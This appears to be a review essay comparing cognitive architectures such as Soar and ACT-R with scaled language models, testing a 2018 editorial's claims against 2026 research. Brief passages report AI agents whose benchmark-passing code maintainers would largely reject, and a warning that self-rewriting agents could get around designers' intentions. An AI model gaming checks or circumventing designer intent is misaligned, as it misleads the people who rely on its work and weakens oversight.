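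DUAL PECCS does copy human organisation, and its developers integrated it with both ACT-R and CLARION, which rest on different theories of the mind. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems* (Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues, 2016) explains how to do the same with Soar and LIDA. But the test did not compare DUAL PECCS with a system that had the same knowledge and a less human design, so it can't show that the human design produced the score. DUAL PECCS also did not solve the size problem, because its conceptual space held only 300 concepts.

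### Language models inside an architecture

The companion article argued that the neural level "can be considered irrelevant" to both of the problems it described, and that researchers should work with more abstract representations. This turned out to be wrong about size, because language models, which are neural networks, now supply the broad general knowledge that architectures lacked, without anyone entering it by hand. A current language model can also explain why a whale is the wrong answer to the plankton riddle, although nobody gave it separate stores for prototypes, exemplars and definitions.

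Architecture researchers soon tried to use this knowledge. In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) cite the companion article's diagnosis and suggest several ways to combine the two. In one example, a bus rider asks for the next bus "downtown", and the language model turns the request into symbols. The architecture then looks up the rider's habits, which show that "downtown" means work on weekdays and the gym at weekends. Because today is Saturday, it passes "gym" back to the language model. In other designs, the language model handles perception, fills the architecture's memory with facts or writes its rules.

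*Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* uses Soar's impasses for the same purpose. When the architecture can't choose an action, it queries the language model for several answers and scores them against its knowledge of the situation. Joshi and Ustun had not tested this, but they discuss STARS, a Soar-based system in which a language model suggests actions and the system analyses and repairs them. STARS did not complete its tasks more often when the language model also made the final choice. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a similar division of labour for a robot assistant. The language model translates instructions and provides common sense, while Soar checks its answers and can consult a person before acting on them.

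Oltramari, the editorial's third author, also takes this approach in *Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Systems*, proposing that ACT-R coordinate a neural module and a symbolic one. The neural module processes raw data from the environment and passes patterns to ACT-R's perception. The symbolic module holds knowledge that ACT-R can read and update, and makes logical inferences, which ACT-R's rules do badly. His case against using language models alone rests partly on old failures. For example, when asked for a vegetable about as big as a person's head, GPT-3 suggested broccoli and cucumber rather than pumpkin or cabbage. Such failures are weak evidence about today's models, and the paper reports no test of the combined system.

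Measured results are scarce. Yuan and colleagues had language models write Soar rules for the water-jug puzzle and counted the decision cycles Soar needed to solve it. With rules of thumb from the language models, Soar took on average about twice the minimum number of cycles, roughly a thousandth of what the baseline methods took. This large gain on one small kind of puzzle is evidence that a language model can help Soar, but the case for architectures depends on evidence that Soar can help a language model.

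### Agents built around a language model

The more common approach puts the language model at the centre. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose CoALA, a framework for such agents. They start from a similarity between language models and the if-then rules of older systems. A rule can replace one string of symbols with another. A language model takes a text *X* and assigns a probability *P*(*Y* | *X*) to each possible continuation *Y*, so it behaves like a very large set of rules, each applied with some probability. Soar needed a control structure to turn its rules into an agent, and the authors think language models need one too.

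A CoALA agent has a working memory that persists between calls to the model, and up to three long-term memories for past experiences, facts and skills. The skills are stored in the model's parameters and the agent's code. The agent can act on the outside world, or internally by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing something new. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The agent Reflexion reviews its failed attempts and records lessons, such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", that it can read before trying again. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves working pieces of code as skills. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own skills is riskier than letting it store facts, because the agent could introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions.

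This is close to Soar's cycle, but the language model replaces most of the handwritten rules and ordinary text replaces most of the symbols. CoALA is a way of describing and designing agents, and the paper does not test whether agents that follow it more closely perform better. Some of the agents the paper describes have no long-term memory.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* examined 42 specialised systems and eight general frameworks for building agents, and found that they reproduce many mechanisms of older cognitive architectures, often "through independent convergence rather than documented inheritance". This is good evidence for the integration claim, because engineers with no particular interest in cognitive architectures still found that language models needed memory, control and ways to recover from failure.

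It is weaker evidence for the human-likeness claim. Almost any system that works for a long time needs somewhere to keep current information and somewhere to keep the rest, so engineers may have kept arriving at these parts of the human mind for that reason, rather than because the human design is the right one. A language agent's store of text files also need not have the forgetting or limited capacity of human memory. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) presents an agent that plans, reflects and even "dreams", but describes its approach as functional rather than strictly structural, with modules that developers can swap according to how well they perform. The hybrids based on Soar and ACT-R keep more of the human design, which comes from those architectures, but their language models learned very differently from people.

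The agents also lack some of the connections between mechanisms that made the older architectures distinctive, such as Soar's route from an impasse to a new rule. The review found modern versions of each step in that route but no system that joined them all. It proposes experiments to test whether such combinations help.

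## How the position compares with scaling

The developers of today's strongest AI systems took a different approach from the one the editorial recommended. They trained ever larger versions of one general-purpose kind of neural network to predict text, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

### The argument for scaling

The best-known argument for this route came from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a year after the editorial. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs as computation gets cheaper. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of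 researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern occurred in Go twenty years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton concluded that designs based on "how we think we think" fail in the long run. That counts directly against the human-likeness claim, but less against the integration claim, because each of his examples is a single ability. Sutton also wanted researchers to build in general learning methods, and a defender of Soar could say that chunking, which works on any task, is one. It is harder to defend thousands of handwritten rules this way.

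A year later, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the benefits of scale. They measured a model's loss, which is the error measure from the Centaur comparison applied to the next piece of text. As long as data and computation are not the bottleneck, the loss *L* depends on the number of parameters *N* like this:

*L* = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *N*c is a constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of 16%. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 5%. After the tenfold increase, its loss would be 2.52 and the probability about 8%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Other versions of the law add a minimum loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

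Sutton's essay and the 2020 law are now dated, and size alone no longer describes how models improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period came mostly from the training that follows text prediction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

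Better data matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public data and public model designs from each year. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

Text prediction has recently started improving quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, uses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The cause is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of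 research at once. If so, the recent rate partly reflects catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

None of these improvements required a theory of the parts of a mind. A supporter of the human-likeness claim therefore has to argue either that this progress will stop short of general AI or that a human-like design would reach it sooner.

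### Lieto's case against today's systems

Lieto has argued that current systems are much further from human intelligence than they look. On the closing slide of his 2024 talk, he wrote that in real-world contexts "the gap between natural and artificial intelligence is still enormous". He predicted that cognitive architectures would play a major role both in developing AI and in understanding the mind. On an earlier slide, he credits almost the same remark to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who made it in 2014, before AlphaGo or ChatGPT existed.

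Lieto had given more detailed reasons in *Sono solo parole* ("They're only words"), a 2023 article about ChatGPT written with Caselli and other colleagues. They argue that a language model has no formal notion of truth, only a probabilistic substitute, so it can't check whether what it is about to write is false. They say the problem is worst in logic, even elementary logic. They acknowledge that GPT-4 no longer made many of the earlier mistakes, but they attribute this partly to people correcting its answers by hand, which they say undermines the claim that larger size produced the gains. They add that, unlike a child, ChatGPT does not learn language through social contact and several senses.

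Lieto repeated much of this in an interview with Elia Margarita Cornelio Marí, a Mexican education researcher (Cornelio Marí, 2025, *La revolución tecnológica de la inteligencia artificial*). He calls language models a technological revolution and says he trains versions of them for his students to revise with. He also compares them to parrots, recalling an Italian television poll from around 1990 in which people named the parrot as the most intelligent animal because it can imitate speech.

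Lieto told Cornelio Marí that today's systems are specialised, with one program making medical diagnoses and another generating language. He said they are also weak in logic and do not really understand what they produce. Cognitive design aims instead for a system that is fairly good at many things at once, as people are. Lieto also said that language models improve "thanks to us", because human annotators tell them the right answers, whereas people reorganise their own knowledge to make room for new concepts.

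### What events have overtaken

The complaint about specialisation was already out of date when the interview took place in early 2025, since GPT-4o could handle text, images and speech. The complaint about logic has held up even less well, because by November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative.

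Caselli and colleagues were right that the lack of any check on truth is a weakness, but developers have partly remedied it. They give models tasks with clear right answers, such as coding and mathematical proofs, check the results with software that does not have to reason as people do, and reward the correct ones.

Automatic checking also means that human correction can't explain all the progress. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, this method accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by models trained to reason. People still choose the tasks and write most of the text that models start from, so Lieto is right that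 the models depend on us, though no longer for each correct answer.

Lieto's claim about understanding is harder to test. If a system produces a mathematician's output, he can reply that inferring a mathematician's understanding from it is the ascription fallacy. He can use that reply to defend a claim about how the system works, but not the claim that such systems are bad at logic.

### The editorial's hard problems in 2026

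The editorial's list of hard problems is a fairer test, because its authors chose it before language models became strong.

*Common sense.* In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models nine sets of questions about the physical world, such as what floats, dissolves or bounces. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and are weaker than current ones, averaged 81% on these questions and 85% on language tasks, including one about categories. But answering short questions is easier than keeping track of a whole place. Transformer describes an experiment in which networks learned to give almost perfect driving directions for New York, but their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. Google's Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds from a description, can sustain them for only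 a few minutes.

*Selective attention.* Language models have a mechanism called attention, which weighs how much each word matters to the others. In Caselli and colleagues' example, "the cat chased the mouse and ate it", the mechanism links "it" more strongly to "mouse" than to "cat". Linking words is a much narrower skill than picking out what matters in a busy scene or a long investigation, so the shared name is not evidence that models have solved selective attention.

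Waymo's cars combine data from cameras, radar and laser sensors well enough to drive themselves, although Transformer notes that one might still go round in circles for no apparent reason. This is strong performance, but it comes from the kind of specialised system Lieto complained about. Neither a Waymo nor a language model can both drive a car and write an essay.

Language models can now carry out many long, complicated tasks on their own, according to Transformer, though they are often unreliable when a task has many steps. Completing such tasks requires a system to plan, act on the results and correct some of its own mistakes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

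AI agents can pass an automatic check without doing the job well. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 investigation found that project maintainers would reject about half of AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

If the agents could not tell that their work fell short, they failed at monitoring, which is one of the editorial's hard problems. This supports Lieto's view that a gap remains, but it doesn't show that a human-like architecture would close that gap.

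Whether a language model learns from few examples depends on whether its training counts. A model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in a prompt. One of Han and colleagues' tasks tests whether a model can give the right grammatical form of an invented word, which it cannot have memorised. But the model can do this only because it has already seen an enormous amount of text. Caselli and colleagues put the training data for GPT-3, a model from 2020, at 300 billion words, which would take about 3,800 years to hear at 150 words a minute, day and night.

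### Learning with little experience, and learning on the job

Transformer makes the same comparison with driving. The article's author learned to drive in Florida with 50 hours of supervised practice, which would be 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is unfair because Waymo's cars kept accumulating miles long after they could drive, and because a teenager starts with years of practice at seeing and moving, as well as whatever evolution provides. Even so, the difference is so large that it probably reflects a real advantage in how people learn.

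Language models also learn little from their own work. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so conversations and failed tasks do not change them. An agent can keep notes on its failures and read them next time, but the notes do not reorganise what the model knows. This is close to what Lieto meant when he contrasted language models with people, and his criticism is strongest here. Soar has an advantage because chunking adds new rules while the system runs, though only for situations that its existing knowledge can analyse.

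Physical skill is the other clear weakness. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a Meta system that learns to predict how scenes will change, moved unfamiliar objects on command. Such systems are still at an early stage, and Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds general-purpose ones, told Transformer they were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a 2019 language model. The most useful training data would be first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. A shortage of data is a different problem from a faulty design, and if more video overcomes the weakness, that will count as another success for scaling.

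### Modules that nobody designed

Han and colleagues mainly asked whether a trained network develops a division of labour like the brain's. People use largely separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as mathematics and code, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. The researchers assembled 46 tasks across these four domains and wrote each question in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

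They then looked for the artificial neurons responsible for the difference. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two versions by how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1% for each task and compared the sets. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

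To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced the neurons' activity on one version of a question with their activity on the other version. They did this with the neurons from one task and measured how far accuracy fell on the other tasks.

| Source of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
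| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The pattern appeared in all six models, which have between 24 and 123 billion parameters. GPT-2, which was too weak to do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that the separation prevents interference, because if the same neurons handled everything, learning about one subject would damage what the network had learned about another. Saving energy, a common explanation for the brain's specialisation, can't be the reason here, because training does not penalise a network for using more neurons.

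The resemblance to the brain is looser than the paper's title implies. Scientists have not tested many of the 46 tasks on people in scanners, so the researchers assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does. An overlap of 12.9% is small, and some tasks within a domain are near-duplicates, such as the same sums in digits and in words. Han and colleagues compare the result to wings evolving separately in birds and bats, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so the models and brains are not fully independent. Even a perfect match would show only that the divisions are the same, because a network could keep physics and grammar apart, as the brain does, and still process each in an entirely different way.

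The result weakens Lieto's case for designing this kind of organisation by hand, since the organisation arose from training on text. It also gives some support to the idea that a general system needs internal divisions, though the study did not test whether a model without them would do worse. The divisions also differ from those in Soar, which separates working memory, long-term memory and the choice of action, and uses all three for every subject. Language models seem to have acquired a division by subject through training, but engineers still have to add lasting memory and a decision loop to turn them into agents.

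Designing the divisions may have a different benefit. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Badr AlKhamissi and others, who built brain-like specialisation into a language model. The model reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer. This modestly supports human-like design, and it fits Lieto's interest in explanation better than his hopes for more capable AI.

### Researchers who want another design

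Several prominent researchers share Lieto's doubts about scaling, although most of them do not propose cognitive architectures instead. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. He wants one system that learns to predict the world in abstract terms, ignoring unimportant detail, and another that acts and learns from the consequences, with each training the other. His proposal is the closest of the new ones to the editorial's call for integration, and his company has raised over a billion dollars to pursue it.

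David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has raised a similar sum to build systems that learn from their own experience, without human data. He studied under Sutton and keeps Sutton's preference for general methods while rejecting language models. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, is closer to Lieto. He thinks the human mind works by continually revising a graph of concepts, and that language models need a symbolic component to produce truly new ideas. Transformer notes that it would be hard to prove that a combined system had done so. Cao's company offered the example of a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but when Transformer's staff gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them.

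Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who worked at DeepMind, questions whether the human mind is the right standard. He suggests that people may be better than machines only at learning what matters in human life, and that an AI that predicts how proteins fold has little use for an instinct for faces. He also thinks a system modelled on the brain might be more dangerous than a language model, which absorbs roughly normal human values from its training text.

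Most leading researchers still expect more data and computation to make models stronger in the near future, according to Transformer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that general AI needs one or two more big ideas at about 50%. Those ideas may not have to come from people. Sutton argued in 2019 that the search for good designs "should be by our methods, not by us". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, Lorica reports.
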